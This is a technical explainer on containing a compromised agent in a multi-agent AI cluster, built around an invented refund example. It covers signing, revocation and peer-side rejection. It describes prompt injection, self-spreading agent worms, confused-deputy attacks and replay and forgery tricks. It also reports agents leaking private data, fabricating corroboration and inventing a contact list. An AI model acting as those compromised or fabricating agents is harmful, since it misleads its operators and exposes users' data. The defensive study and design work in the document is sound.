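# Containing a compromised AI agent in a multi-agent cluster with signed messages, identity revocation and peer-side rejection

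## How a compromised agent influences its peers, and what containment has to stop

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, calls tools such as a web browser or a payment system, and exchanges messages. The model plans a step, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as text before it plans the next step. Agents that exchange messages to do shared work form a cluster, which may be run by one organisation or several. An attacker or a fault can start to control one agent's actions while its messages look the same to the other agents as before. Containment means cutting off this compromised agent and limiting the harm its output can still do.

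An agent's trust level is how much authority its word carries, and it depends on who runs the agent, what it reads and what it may do. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three situations in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. Where one organisation runs every agent, trust is based on provenance, since the organisation knows where each agent came from. Where several organisations share a set of rules, trust is based on those rules. Between strangers on the open internet, an agent has to verify its counterpart or do without trust. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, deliberate connections between agents were still rare. The main exception was coding tools in which a lead agent starts worker agents for parts of a task. Agents also interact without anyone planning it, through shared documents, calendars and code.

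### The refund cluster

Every section uses the same example, which is invented, as are all its figures. A retailer handles refunds with eight agents. Supervisor receives customers' claims and hands out the work. Reader fetches outside web pages, such as courier tracking pages, and has a low trust level because anyone can publish a web page. Reviewer compares each claim with the refund policy. Payments can send money and has a high trust level. Records keeps the case files that the other agents read and write, which makes it the cluster's shared memory. Two Workers, which Supervisor started, do the routine parts of a case. Supplier, which another company runs, confirms that returned goods have arrived.

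At second 0, an attacker gains control of Reader's behaviour. Reader sends two messages a second. At second 60, an operator orders it into quarantine, cutting it off from peers, tools and shared memory while keeping its state for investigation. By then Reader has sent 120 messages, and the order does not recall them.

### Hashes, keys and credentials

Containment relies on a few cryptographic tools. One is the *hash function*, which turns a message of any length into a short string called its hash. Changing one character of the message produces a very different hash, and with a good function nobody can find two messages with the same hash in any practical amount of time. The hash can therefore stand in for the message.

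A *key pair* consists of two linked numbers, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that anyone can have. Computing the private key from the public one would take impossibly long. The owner uses the private key to compute a *signature* over a message, usually over its hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. If Reader signs "parcel 4417 arrived damaged" and someone changes the parcel number in transit, the check fails.

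A *shared-secret code*, of which HMAC is the standard form, takes less computation. The sender computes a code from the message and a secret it shares with the recipient, and the recipient repeats the computation and compares the results. But anyone who can check a code can also produce one, so if all eight agents shared one secret, Reader could write to Payments in Supervisor's name. This isn't a problem when a single program both issues and checks the codes. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) built an authorisation broker that stands between agents and their tools and holds the secret itself, and it accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens.

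A *credential* is a signed statement by an issuer that ties a key to an agent and sets out what the agent may do and until when. *Revocation* is the issuer's withdrawal of a credential before it expires. A revoked credential still has a valid signature and a future expiry date, so it looks the same as a good one, and recipients must learn of the revocation from another source. The *exposure window* is the time after the decision to revoke during which some recipient still accepts the revoked agent.

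### Three kinds of compromise

Reader can come under an attacker's control in three ways, and a defence that works against one may do nothing about another.

The attacker may do no more than mislead the model. In prompt injection, Reader opens a web page and the model treats text on it as an instruction when it should treat it as data. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) traces this weakness to the fact that operators' instructions, tool output and peers' messages all enter one context window and all influence what the model produces. The attacker never touches Reader's key, because Reader's own software uses it to sign the false messages. Every signature check passes, since a valid signature shows who sent a claim but not whether the claim is true. Keeping the key in special hardware therefore doesn't help. Limiting what Reader may do does help, provided that code outside the model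 enforces the limit. Dantuluri and Sundi judge a whole system by whether the agent can exceed the authority it was given even when the attacker dictates everything the model writes. The software around the model remains sound, so an ordinary shutdown command still stops Reader.

An attacker who takes over the process itself or steals its private key is harder to contain. Malicious code on Reader's machine can sign any message and ignore the shutdown command. An attacker with a copy of the key can keep sending messages in Reader's name from somewhere else after the operator switches Reader off, so recipients have to stop accepting the key. One partial defence ties a credential to the particular running program it was meant for, so that a copy fails elsewhere, but this depends on the system that establishes each program's identity. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker refused stolen tokens on this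 ground but, as they had expected, accepted a stolen token when they let the attacker present the victim's program identity as well.

The attacker may instead compromise a service that the whole cluster relies on. If the attacker controls the credential issuer, revoking Reader is almost pointless, because the attacker can issue a fresh credential under a new name or under Payments' name. A compromised signing service produces valid signatures for every agent whose key it holds. A receiving gate is the ordinary program code, outside the language model, that accepts or refuses each incoming message or action. If a gate fails, only the agent behind it is exposed. Dantuluri and Sundi leave out the case of a compromised shared service and assume the infrastructure is sound. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey), include it among four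 starting positions for an attacker: outside the cluster, at an authorised user's interface, in control of one or more member agents, or in control of shared components such as the message router or the monitoring. Across 197 works, they found little direct evidence on attacks against control components compared with the evidence on spread between agents.

### Routes of influence

The most obvious way for a compromised agent to influence its peers is through direct messages. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) sets the standard that one agent's message should remain a bounded contribution to another's work and not become an unverified control signal. This is hard to enforce in natural language because a report such as "the courier confirms the damage" reaches the receiving model through the same channel as "the courier confirms the damage, so pay the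 claim", which adds an instruction.

A trusted peer can also pass on the compromised agent's message. Reviewer reads Reader's false damage report, writes a summary for Supervisor and signs it with its own key. The signature is valid, but the summary may not mention Reader. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks that researchers staged on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents. In one, an agent reworded the attacker's request as its own and sent it to a second agent, which disclosed private medical details over five messages. Nothing after the first hop pointed back to the attacker, so blocking the attacker's messages to the second agent would not have stopped the disclosure.

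Shared memory makes a compromised agent's influence persist. An entry that Reader writes into Records at second 10 is still there for the Workers at second 600, long after Reader has gone. Reid and colleagues describe a case with no attacker, from a public experiment in which agents from several companies shared files and a group chat. In mid-2025, one agent invented a contact list of 93 people. A second agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a matching name. Every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list was real, so the belief could spread through the file system without any messages. Four agents searched for the list for four days, even though humans repeatedly corrected them.

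Tool results are easy to overlook. Suppose Payments looks up a customer's bank details in a table that Reader filled in at second 20. The lookup is a database query, so Payments has no sender to distrust and no signature from Reader to check. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tool is both something agents need permission to use and a source of content that may come from anyone. Its example is an email inbox.

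The remaining route is delegation, in which one agent grants part of its authority to another. *DelegateGuard* (2026) stresses that delegation transfers authority as well as data. An attacker who controls the recipient can therefore use the authority it was granted. Dantuluri and Sundi measured the reach of a compromised sub-agent in 2,000 randomised scenarios, in a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions. A sub-agent with its parent's full credential could carry out all 8,100, while one with a credential narrowed to its task could carry out 1.5 on average. The low figure is almost guaranteed by the setup, since the narrowed credential covers only the task, but the gap gives an idea of how much unnecessary access careless delegation can give an attacker. Grants can also outlast the agent that made them. Reid and colleagues describe sub-agents that keep running ungoverned after their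 supervisor has stopped. In the refund cluster, quarantining only Supervisor would leave two Workers running.

### The confused deputy

An attacker who controls Reader, which cannot send money, will try to get Payments to send it. This is the confused deputy problem, named after a 1988 article by Norm Hardy that *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) cites in its study of agent frameworks. Hardy's deputy was a compiler with permission to write to certain system files. A user without that permission named the billing file as the output file, and the compiler overwrote the bills because it had no way to distinguish its own permission from the user's.

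*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) formally defines a confused deputy attack using R, the set of permitted pairs of actor and resource. The attack occurs when (user, resource) ∉ R, (agent, resource) ∈ R, and the agent carries out the user's request with its own permission. For example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent that has access for everyone's salary, and the agent provides it. In the refund cluster, (Reader, refund account) ∉ R while (Payments, refund account) ∈ R.

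Language models readily carry out requests, and Reid and colleagues observe that training generally does not teach them to question the authority behind a prompt. Knowing for certain who is asking does not help Payments either. Surapani and colleagues separate authentication, which establishes who sent a request, from authorisation, which determines whether the sender may have what it asks for. They propose one structure that records who passed authority to whom and another that records where the content behind a request came from and where it can flow. Suppose Supervisor orders Payments to refund £400 because of Reader's report. The chain of authority from the retailer through Supervisor to Payments is valid, but the chain of content runs back through Reader to a stranger's web page. Only a gate that checks both chains has grounds to refuse.

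Common software for building agents leaves this check to the developer. Dantuluri and Sundi examined three frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found no built-in confinement in any of them, though they concede that none is intended to be an authorisation system. They found a partial safeguard in the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. They ran their attack scenario only on LangGraph and judged the rest from code or specifications. Both work for a company that sells a product in this field.

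### Evidence that compromise spreads

In the experiments so far, researchers staged the attacks themselves, so the results show what can happen but not how often it happens in ordinary deployments. Zhang and colleagues built a self-spreading attack and tested it on an isolated network against a popular open-source agent framework. The attack succeeded in 63 per cent of 2,250 trials across five language models, and in further runs it passed through as many as five agents in succession. The chains weakened mainly because models garbled the text as they passed it on. The framework's existing isolation settings stopped the attack completely, but hardly any of the public configurations the team surveyed had effective controls enabled.

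On the Microsoft platform, one message reached all six agents in a test group. Each disclosed private data and forwarded the message to another agent, and it circulated for more than twelve minutes, until the agents hit their action limits. In another test, a false accusation against one agent drew 299 comments from 42 agents, 108 of them from the agent the attacker had manipulated into posting it. Other agents made up corroboration. Some agents resisted when several of the attacker's accounts vouched for each other, and one said that such agreement did not establish credentials. Six agents is a small group, and the models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and variants of the GPT-5 class) are at least a generation behind the current ones.

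Spread is also very uneven. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) followed contaminated shared files through simulated groups of 30 agents. Agents infected early passed the infection to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, and an outbreak grows when that average is above one. But 53 per cent of the infected agents infected nobody, and the most prolific 20 per cent accounted for 69 per cent of transmissions. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read agent in their run. By that measure, Supervisor and Records are a greater concern in the refund cluster than either Worker, because nearly every agent reads their output.

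It is less clear than the totals suggest how much of this comes from the connections between agents and how much from weaknesses that a lone agent would also show. Yang and colleagues found 21 evaluations of failures that a single agent could in principle also suffer, but only six of them tested a single agent for comparison.

### From prevention to recovery

Prevention means keeping Reader's model from following the web page's instructions. Detection means noticing that it has followed them. Containment means stopping Reader from influencing anyone further, and recovery means finding and repairing what its 120 messages have already changed. Reid and colleagues group everything after prevention under recovery. Yang and colleagues keep containment and recovery apart because removing the source leaves in place any copies in memory, authority it has delegated and agents it has started. They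 also found that researchers test recovery less directly than prevention or containment.

Containment starts from the premise that prevention has failed. Without it a compromised agent simply keeps its powers. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, another survey of agent security, describe the mismatch: systems fix an agent's permissions when it logs in, while its trustworthiness changes with everything it reads. Reader's credential allows exactly as much at second 1 as it did the second before the attack. Bringing the two back into line takes a series of steps:

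1. Give each agent an identity and a key, and have it sign its messages.
2. Check, whenever a message arrives, that the sender's credential still stands (a live credential check).
3. Decide which agent to quarantine, and on whose word.
4. Spread that decision to every receiving gate, including the one at Supplier's company.
5. Have each peer's own gate refuse Reader's messages, which is peer-side rejection.
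6. Trace and remove contaminated content, meaning whatever came from Reader or derives from its output, such as Reviewer's summary and the entries in Records.
7. Keep a tamper-evident log, in which anyone can detect a later change or removal, from beginning to end.
8. Test the whole sequence before relying on it.

Identities, signatures and the log have to be in use before second 0. Nobody can sign a message after the fact, and without signatures, an investigator who starts at second 61 has only the sender names on the messages, which a compromised agent may have been able to forge.

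## Giving each agent an identity and signing its messages

Before second 0, the retailer has to decide what the name "Reader" refers to. It could be a role, meaning whatever program currently fetches web pages for the cluster. It could be one running instance of that program, from start to stop. Or it could be an instance with a fixed model and configuration, so changing either creates a new identity. The choice matters because an operator can revoke only something that has its own name and key.

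### What an identity names

Role names are convenient because they stay the same across restarts, but two programs that share a name and key can't be told apart by their signatures. Suppose both Workers sign with the same key under the name "worker", and an attacker takes over one of them. No gate can refuse one Worker's messages and accept the other's. The operator can revoke the shared credential and stop both Workers, or leave it in place and keep accepting the attacker's messages. Giving the healthy Worker a new credential would solve this, but the operator would first have to find out which Worker is healthy by some other means. If all eight agents run under one service account, quarantining Reader means stopping the whole cluster.

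An agent's name can include both its role and its instance. *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (Rodriguez, 2026) builds names from the organisation that vouches for the agent, a path describing what the agent does, and a unique identifier. Moving Reader to another server leaves its name unchanged, so old log entries still refer to it. Changing its path, say from fetching pages to approving claims, makes it a new agent that needs a new identifier and credential.

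AGNTCY, an open project that builds infrastructure for agents, goes further and ties identity to a configuration in its directory. *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (Muscariello, Pandey and Polic, 2025) explains that the directory names each agent's record by the hash of its contents. Any change to the definition produces a new identifier, so an investigator can tell exactly which definition a record refers to. But if the hash is the only identity, the problem of the two Workers returns, because identical definitions have identical hashes. *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)* (Yakung, 2026), an individual's proposal and not an adopted standard, combines the approaches. Its credential contains the agent's name, a unique number for the credential, an identifier for the tree of tasks it belongs to and, optionally, a checksum of the agent's program.

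A configuration hash can reveal that someone has swapped Reader's software, but it can't detect what happened at second 0 if the attacker only misled the model, because that changes the text in the model's context and not the program or its settings. The retailer also can't hash a model that another company hosts, so it has to rely on the version name that company reports.

It makes sense to give each running instance in the refund cluster its own key and to record its role and configuration hash in its credential. A restarted Reader gets a new instance name and key, so the operator can revoke the old instance permanently without making an exception for its replacement.

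### Who holds the private key

The simplest place to keep the key is with the agent's own process, typically in a file or an environment variable, where any program running under the same user account can usually read it. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) reviews a 2025 incident in which malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by getting AI tools already on those machines to search for them. An attacker who has only misled the model may also obtain the key if the agent has a tool that reads files.

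The retailer could instead run a separate signing service. Reader's software sends each outgoing message to the service, which returns a signature, so the key never enters Reader's process. An attacker who controls that process can still have any text signed as Reader, but only until the operator closes Reader's account with the service. The service can also fill in parts of the message. In *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026), a protocol in which messages carry evidence for their claims, the signer sets the time and the one-time value, and refuses any message whose sender field names someone other than the caller. Because the signer sets the time, the attacker can't date messages in the future and save them for later. But the service is one more shared component whose compromise would expose every agent, and if it fails, no agent can send anything.

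Secure hardware is the third option. A dedicated chip, or an isolated part of the processor, computes signatures without ever releasing the key. Ganesan's design places keys in such hardware under a separate program, the authenticator, and grades the protection on four levels:

- Level 0 means keys in ordinary software.
- Level 1 means the operating system's key store without hardware isolation, or only an identity from a cloud provider.
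- Level 2 means dedicated secure hardware, with the agent's software unprotected.
- Level 3 means hardware that also isolates the agent's code.

Malicious code on the same machine can't extract a hardware-held key, but it can request signatures from the authenticator. The authenticator is supposed to reject requests from any process it didn't launch. Ganesan concedes that this check is weaker where the operating system can't reliably establish which process started which. Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation, so there are no measurements of how well the check works.

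None of these arrangements stops a misled Reader from signing false reports. If the key was kept in Reader's process, the attacker may still have a working copy after second 60, whereas a signing service or hardware leaves the attacker with at most some messages signed earlier, which recipients can reject by their age. A signing service looks like the better choice for the retailer's seven agents, provided that it runs on a machine none of them can reach except to request signatures. Supplier's company would hold Supplier's key itself.

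### A signed message from Reader to Reviewer

At second 10, Reader tells Reviewer that a parcel arrived damaged. The message has eight fields, and the signature covers all of them.

| Field | Value | What an attacker could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender instance | reader-7f3a | Replace Reader's signature with another agent's and present that agent as the author |
| Recipient | reviewer-c210 | Deliver the report to Payments as if Reader had sent it there |
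| Task | refund-4417 | Reuse the report in another customer's case |
| Message number | 14 | Hold back message 13 without Reviewer noticing |
| Time | 10:00:10 UTC, which is second 10 | Store the report and deliver it next month |
| One-time value | A long random number beginning b81e | Deliver the report twice within a few minutes |
| Hashes of the messages it builds on | The hash of Supervisor's request, beginning 9c1e | Present the report as the answer to a different request |
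| Payload | "Parcel 4417 arrived damaged" | Change the parcel number |

An attacker can alter any field the signature doesn't cover, and the signature will still verify. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny) describes the extreme case, in which a signature covers no part of the message and anyone who intercepts it could attach it to any other message.

Each sender numbers its messages to each recipient separately. If Reader used one counter for all its peers, Reviewer would see a gap every time Reader wrote to Supervisor, so a gap would not reliably show that a message to Reviewer was missing. Numbering also helps detect copied keys, because two programs signing as the same instance will eventually use the same number. Ganesan's design treats a counter that fails to increase as a sign of cloning and revokes the credential.

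Reviewer uses both the time and the one-time value to reject repeated messages. Checking the time lets it reject old messages, so it only has to remember the one-time values from recent ones instead of every value it has ever seen. Without the one-time value, an attacker could repeat a message as often as it liked while the message was still recent.

A message can refer to an earlier one by including a hash of the whole earlier message. The earlier message's signature is shorter and already there, but Backman and colleagues describe an attack on references that use it. An attacker intercepts a signed request, writes a different one, and constructs a new key under which the different request has the same signature bytes. The recipient answers the attacker's request and includes those bytes in the answer. The attacker forwards the answer to the original requester, which finds its own signature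 inside and concludes that the answer is to its own request. A hash of the whole message prevents this because the attacker's request has a different hash.

Reader's key may also sign other things, such as a delegation to another agent. Ghosh therefore includes a label for the object's type in the signed bytes, so that nobody can present a signed delegation as a message or a signed message as a delegation.

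### The order of the recipient's checks

Reviewer's receiving gate runs the checks before any of the text reaches the model. The order of the checks below is adapted from Ghosh's and Ganesan's to fit the eight fields.

1. Parse the message strictly, and refuse it if a field is missing, repeated or unknown.
2. Look up the sender's public key in the gate's own records, and confirm that the message uses the signature method agreed for that key.
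3. Rebuild the signed bytes and verify the signature. If the signature covers only a hash of the payload, compute the payload's hash and compare.
4. Check that the sender's credential still stands.
5. Confirm that the message names this recipient and a task the recipient is working on.
6. Compare the time with the gate's clock, look for the one-time value among those already seen, and compare the message number with the last one.
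7. Find the earlier messages whose hashes the message lists.
8. Record the one-time value and the number, apply the rules on what this sender may ask for, and pass the payload to the model.

The second check is easy to get wrong. An attacker can sign with its own key, so a valid signature doesn't prove that reader-7f3a sent the message until the gate confirms that the key belongs to reader-7f3a. Backman and colleagues also describe a subtler attack. The gate expects a public-key signature, but the attacker sends an HMAC computed with Reader's public key as the secret. If the gate runs an HMAC check with that same public key, it accepts the forgery. Fixing the algorithm for each key in advance prevents this.

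The gate has to verify the signature before it does anything that changes its memory. Otherwise an attacker with no key could send a forgery numbered 9,999, and the gate would record that number and treat Reader's genuine message 15 as old. For a similar reason, Ghosh places the recipient check before the replay check, so that a message meant for someone else doesn't use up a one-time value. Ganesan's verifier checks revocation first, which works well when the gate keeps the list of revoked credentials in its own memory. If each lookup requires a network query, it is safer to verify the signature first, because otherwise anyone could flood the credential service by sending invalid messages to the gates.

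The older the messages the gate accepts, the more one-time values it has to store. Ghosh's defaults are to accept messages dated within 300 seconds of the recipient's clock, before or after, and to store up to 4,096 values per sender. At two messages a second, Reader would produce 600 values in 300 seconds even if it sent everything to Reviewer. If a sender exceeds the limit, the gate drops the oldest entries and then refuses messages dated no later than the ones it dropped. This can block some genuine messages, but it never lets a replay in.

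A restart may erase the gate's list. Suppose Reviewer restarts at second 30 and an attacker resends the message from second 10. The gate would accept it, because the message is only 20 seconds old, its signature is valid, and the new list is empty. Ghosh's rule is to refuse every message signed before the current list began, here at second 30, and let honest senders send again. The rule depends on reasonably accurate clocks. If two copies of Reviewer run side by side, they also need to share a list, or each will accept the same message once.

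### Individual signatures or a shared secret

If all eight agents shared one HMAC secret, a compromised Reader could sign messages as any of the others. Quarantine would also be harder, because Reader would still have the secret at second 60. The operator would have to give the other seven agents a new secret and make sure none of them still accepted the old one.

Giving each pair of agents its own secret would limit the damage. Eight agents would need 28 secrets (8 × 7 ÷ 2), and Reader would know only seven of them. But only the two agents in a pair could check a code made with their secret, so when Reviewer forwards Reader's report to Payments, Payments can't verify that Reader wrote it. Even if Reviewer handed over the secret, Payments couldn't rule out that Reviewer had written the report. The same problem arises between companies. Supplier's owner could deny confirming that the goods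 came back, because the retailer could have computed the code itself.

With individual signatures, the cluster needs eight key pairs. Any agent can check any message, including one relayed through several others, and revoking Reader's credential doesn't affect the other seven keys. The extra computation hardly matters at this scale. Ghosh measured a median of 0.8 to 1.2 milliseconds to verify a whole message with its attached evidence, so verifying Reader's two messages a second would take about 0.25% of one processor's time.

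### What current protocols authenticate

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol for messages between agents that reached version 1.0.0 in March 2026 and 1.0.1 in May. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, which lists its skills and the address where it takes requests. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets the owner sign the card but does not require it. A signature protects against shadowing, the term Ghumare (2026) uses in *A2A v1.0* for an attack that copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address. Ghumare adds that verifying a card does not show whether the organisation behind the key is trustworthy.

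A2A has no signature for the messages themselves. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) lists the fields of a message, which include its identifier, the task, the sender's role, the content and space for extra data, but not a signature. The sender authenticates by attaching a credential, such as an access token, to each request. After the recipient's server checks the token, the text it passes on or stores carries no proof of origin. AGNTCY also notes that the protocol has no standard way to tie a credential cryptographically to one task. A cluster that uses A2A therefore has to add its own signed message, either in the space for extra data or in the content. Ghosh puts it in the content, so the signature doesn't cover the other parts of the A2A message.

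In TLS, the encryption behind secure web pages, normally only the server proves its identity with a certificate. In mutual TLS, both ends do. If Reader connects directly to Reviewer, Reviewer knows who is at the other end and that nobody has altered the data on the way. This proof applies only to that connection. If Reader's traffic goes through a gateway that opens its own connection to Reviewer, Reviewer authenticates the gateway, not Reader. When Reviewer forwards the report to Payments, it can't attach any proof from the first connection. TLS is still needed for secrecy, because signing a message doesn't hide its contents.

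HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), an internet standard, comes closest to signing each message. HTTP is the protocol that carries web requests, and A2A can run over it. The sender chooses which parts of a request to sign and can include a creation time, an expiry time and a one-time value. Backman and colleagues designed the standard for requests that pass through intermediaries, so ordinary changes along the way, such as reordered header fields, don't break the signature. The signature can cover the request's body only through a hash, which the sender has to put in a header field called Content-Digest and sign. The recipient then has to compare that hash with the body it received. If it checks only the signature, it will accept a request whose body has been replaced. According to Ghosh, another agent protocol, ANP, already signs its requests this way, with a time window and a record of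 one-time values. Because the signature belongs to the HTTP request, the proof is lost if Reviewer copies only the text into Records. Reviewer has to store the signed header fields as well.

SPIFFE is a standard for identifying running programs and establishing which key or token belongs to each. IETF's *OAuth SPIFFE Client Authentication* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body, summarises its terms. A trust domain is a single root of trust, such as the retailer. A SPIFFE ID is a program's name within that domain, and an SVID is the document that proves it. An SVID can be a certificate, a web token or a newer format called a Workload Identity Token, which binds a public key to the program's identity. IETF's *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (2026), also a draft, specifies this binding but leaves to other documents how a program proves that it holds the matching private key. SPIFFE's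 *WIT-SVID* still lists the format as "incubating".

SPIFFE can provide the credential that Reviewer's gate uses in the second check, but it does not sign Reader's report. It also doesn't stop the retailer from giving both Workers the same SPIFFE ID, in which case they would count as one identity. Supplier's company would be a separate trust domain, and the retailer's gates would need that domain's public keys to check anything Supplier sent.

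### Typical failures and their symptoms

In a replay, the recipient acts twice on an order that the sender issued once. For example, Payments refunds the same claim twice, and both orders have valid signatures. The log shows the same one-time value on both orders. If this happens just after a restart, or while two copies of the recipient are running, the fault is probably in how the gate keeps its list of used values. If the one-time values differ, the sender issued two orders, so the sender needs investigating.

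It is harder to spot an agent that relays another agent's claims and signs as their author, as Reviewer does when it summarizes Reader's damage report. The sign is that the agent vouches for something it had no way of knowing. Reviewer never opens web pages, yet its signed message states what a courier's page said. Reviewer should instead forward Reader's original message with its signature intact, or at least list the original's hash in its own message. Ordinary code should fill in that list from whatever entered Reviewer's context for the task, since a misled model could leave Reader out.

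The third failure occurs when two programs read the same bytes differently. Suppose a signed order contains the amount twice, first as £40 and then as £400. The gate's parser keeps the first value and approves a small refund, while the payment tool's parser keeps the last and pays the large one, and the signature is valid for both. Ghosh found several such disagreements while building and testing PCM. One common program reads the network address 0127.0.0.1 as 87.0.0.1 because it treats the leading zero as marking base eight, while another reads it as 127.0.0.1. One parser turns 1e400 into infinity, and another reports an error. Ghosh refuses or leaves unproven anything on which common programs disagree. It also helps if the gate parses the message once and gives the payment tool the parsed result instead of the original text.

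Genuine messages can also fail verification because of harmless differences in formatting. Signer and recipient must compute the signature over identical bytes, but the same data can have its fields in a different order or extra spaces between them. A canonical form fixes one way to write the data, and A2A uses a standard one for its cards. However, the A2A specification contains conflicting instructions. Its rules for preparing a card require the signer to keep an optional field that was explicitly set to its default value, while its list of signing steps requires the signer to remove all properties with default values. Programmers who follow different passages will produce different bytes for the same card, and the recipient will reject a valid signature.

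Repeated failures of this sort tempt operators to switch verification off until someone finds the bug, and Backman and colleagues warn that an attacker can provoke them on purpose by tampering with messages. A gate with verification off shows no symptom in normal use, because it still accepts every genuine message. Operators can test for this by sending the gate a message with a bad signature and checking whether the gate rejects it.

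## Checking at every message that the sender's credential still stands

At second 60 the operator revokes Reader's credential. The credential looks the same afterwards, so a gate needs outside evidence to refuse Reader's 121st message. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), which proposes a protocol for proving who may act on whose behalf, that evidence can be a live answer from the issuer or a recent signed statement of the credential's status. How recent the statement must be depends partly on the risk of the transaction.

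### Asking the issuer or keeping a list

The most direct method is to query the issuer about every message. *OAuth Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardised this query for OAuth, a widely used set of protocols for giving programs access to services. The recipient sends the token to the issuer, which replies whether it is active. Usually this means that the issuer created the token, that it has not expired or been revoked, and that it is valid for this recipient. If Reviewer's gate queries the issuer every time, it refuses the first message it checks after second 60. The exposure window shrinks to the short time between the issuer's answer and the gate's acceptance of the message.

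Each check adds a network round trip, and the issuer has to keep up with checks for every message in the cluster. Operators can reduce the load by letting the gate reuse an answer for a while. But if the gate reuses answers for 30 seconds, it may accept Reader's messages until second 90.

Alternatively, the issuer can publish a signed list of revoked credentials, and each gate keeps a copy. A status list is a compact version in which each credential has one bit in a long string, and the issuer changes that bit when it revokes the credential. The lookup is local and fast, but it misses any revocation made after the copy was published. A gate that can't fetch a new copy could go on using the old one forever, so *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) requires a gate to refuse all actions once its revocation data passes a fixed age.

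The issuer can also push each revocation to the gates as it happens. A revoked credential then works until the revocation arrives, but delivery can fail unnoticed. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) blocked the last step of delivery to half of their gateways. Of 225 calls, 112 still went through, although the servers responsible for those gateways had acknowledged and stored the revocation.

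### Credentials that run out

Short-lived credentials remove the need to notify the gates of a revocation. The issuer makes each credential valid for a few minutes and refuses to renew it after revoking the agent. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests about five minutes. This is a compromise between tokens that recipients check entirely offline, which are very hard to revoke, and a live query at every use, which adds delay. If Reader renewed its credential just before second 60, it can continue for another 300 seconds. A shorter lifetime reduces the time a revoked agent can continue, but then a shorter outage at the issuer can leave every agent without a credential.

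A credential can also expire after a fixed number of uses. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), published by the OpenID Foundation, proposes this for agents because they can take so many actions before a time limit is reached. It calls revocation "largely unsolved" where agents pass on credentials offline. A use limit caps the damage even if the revocation arrives late.

### How many operations get through

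Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, compares these methods by how many operations an agent can still carry out after it is revoked. The analysis borrows from processor design, where several cores keep copies of the same memory and the copies become outdated when one core changes the original. A token is likewise a copy of a permission, and it becomes outdated when the permission is revoked. In the table, v is the number of operations the agent carries out per unit of time.

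| Method | Most operations after revocation | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| The issuer pushes the revocation | v × network delay | 100 × 5 = 500 |
| The credential's status is checked periodically | v × (network delay + time between checks) | 100 × (1 + 23) = 2,400 |
| The credential expires | v × lifetime | 100 × 60 = 6,000 |
| The credential allows n uses | n | 50 |

The simulated agent updated sales records at 100 operations per tick, the simulation's unit of time, and lost its permission at the start. All ten runs gave the same totals. The agent worked at a constant rate, so the simulation does little more than repeat the multiplication, and the exact match isn't independent evidence for the bounds. The figure for periodic checks assumes a network delay of 1 tick, but the scenario sets it at 5. Using 5 would raise the bound to 2,800.

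Only the use limit caps the damage regardless of the agent's speed. After n operations, the agent has to return to the issuer to renew its credential, and the issuer refuses if it has revoked the agent. An agent revoked after k operations can therefore perform at most n − k more. A lower limit reduces that number but requires more frequent renewal. Parakhin estimates that one operation in 50 needs a round trip to the issuer with a limit of 50, and one in ten with a limit of 10.

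For slow agents, a use limit may achieve little. In a second scenario, ten agents in a bank's payment chain each had a 50 per cent chance of acting in any tick. Pushed revocation let through 14.9 operations on average, compared with 29.9 with expiring credentials and 32.3 with a 60-use limit. In a third scenario, no credentials ever expired, because they had a lifetime of 3,000 ticks and the simulation ran for 300. That scenario produced the paper's largest contrast, 16 operations with a use limit against 2,951 with expiring credentials.

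Parakhin also concedes that a use limit ignores how harmful each operation is. An attacker could use all n operations on the most damaging ones. A use limit also doesn't restrict when the credential can be used. A compromised Reader with 20 uses left could send nothing for a month and then send 20 messages, so the credential also needs an expiry date.

### Who keeps the count

In Parakhin's simulation, the agent counts its own operations and goes back to the issuer when it reaches its limit. A compromised agent can skip that step, so the bound holds only if a program outside the agent keeps the count and refuses further use. In *AgentCap* (2026), the gateway that controls access to tools does this. It also checks that the token hasn't expired, that the issuer hasn't revoked it, and that the right agent is presenting it.

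*SAGA* (2025), a security architecture for agents with different owners, has the receiving agent count requests. To contact Reviewer, Reader would first get a one-time key from a central provider and use it to obtain a token from Reviewer. The token has an expiry time and a maximum number of requests, and Reviewer checks both at every request. Once the token expires or reaches its limit, Reader needs another one-time key, which the provider won't issue if Reviewer's owner has blocked Reader. The protocol added only 0.165 seconds to tasks that took the models at least 26 seconds, with the two agents and the provider on three different continents and a limit of ten requests per token.

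These limits apply separately to each pair of agents, so with a limit of 20, Reader could send 20 messages to each of its seven peers, or 140 in all. Delegation creates the same problem. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may buy one item and delegates to two others, which can then buy one each, or two in all. Its solution is a shared count that agents check and reserve from in a single indivisible step, so that two agents can't both reserve the last item.

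A shared count requires a network request for every message, which a use limit was meant to avoid. Goujon also allows the total to be divided among the gates in advance. For example, Supervisor's and Reviewer's gates could each accept 8 of Reader's 20 messages and Records' gate the other 4, without communicating with each other. But Reader may then run out of uses at one gate while it still has some left at another.

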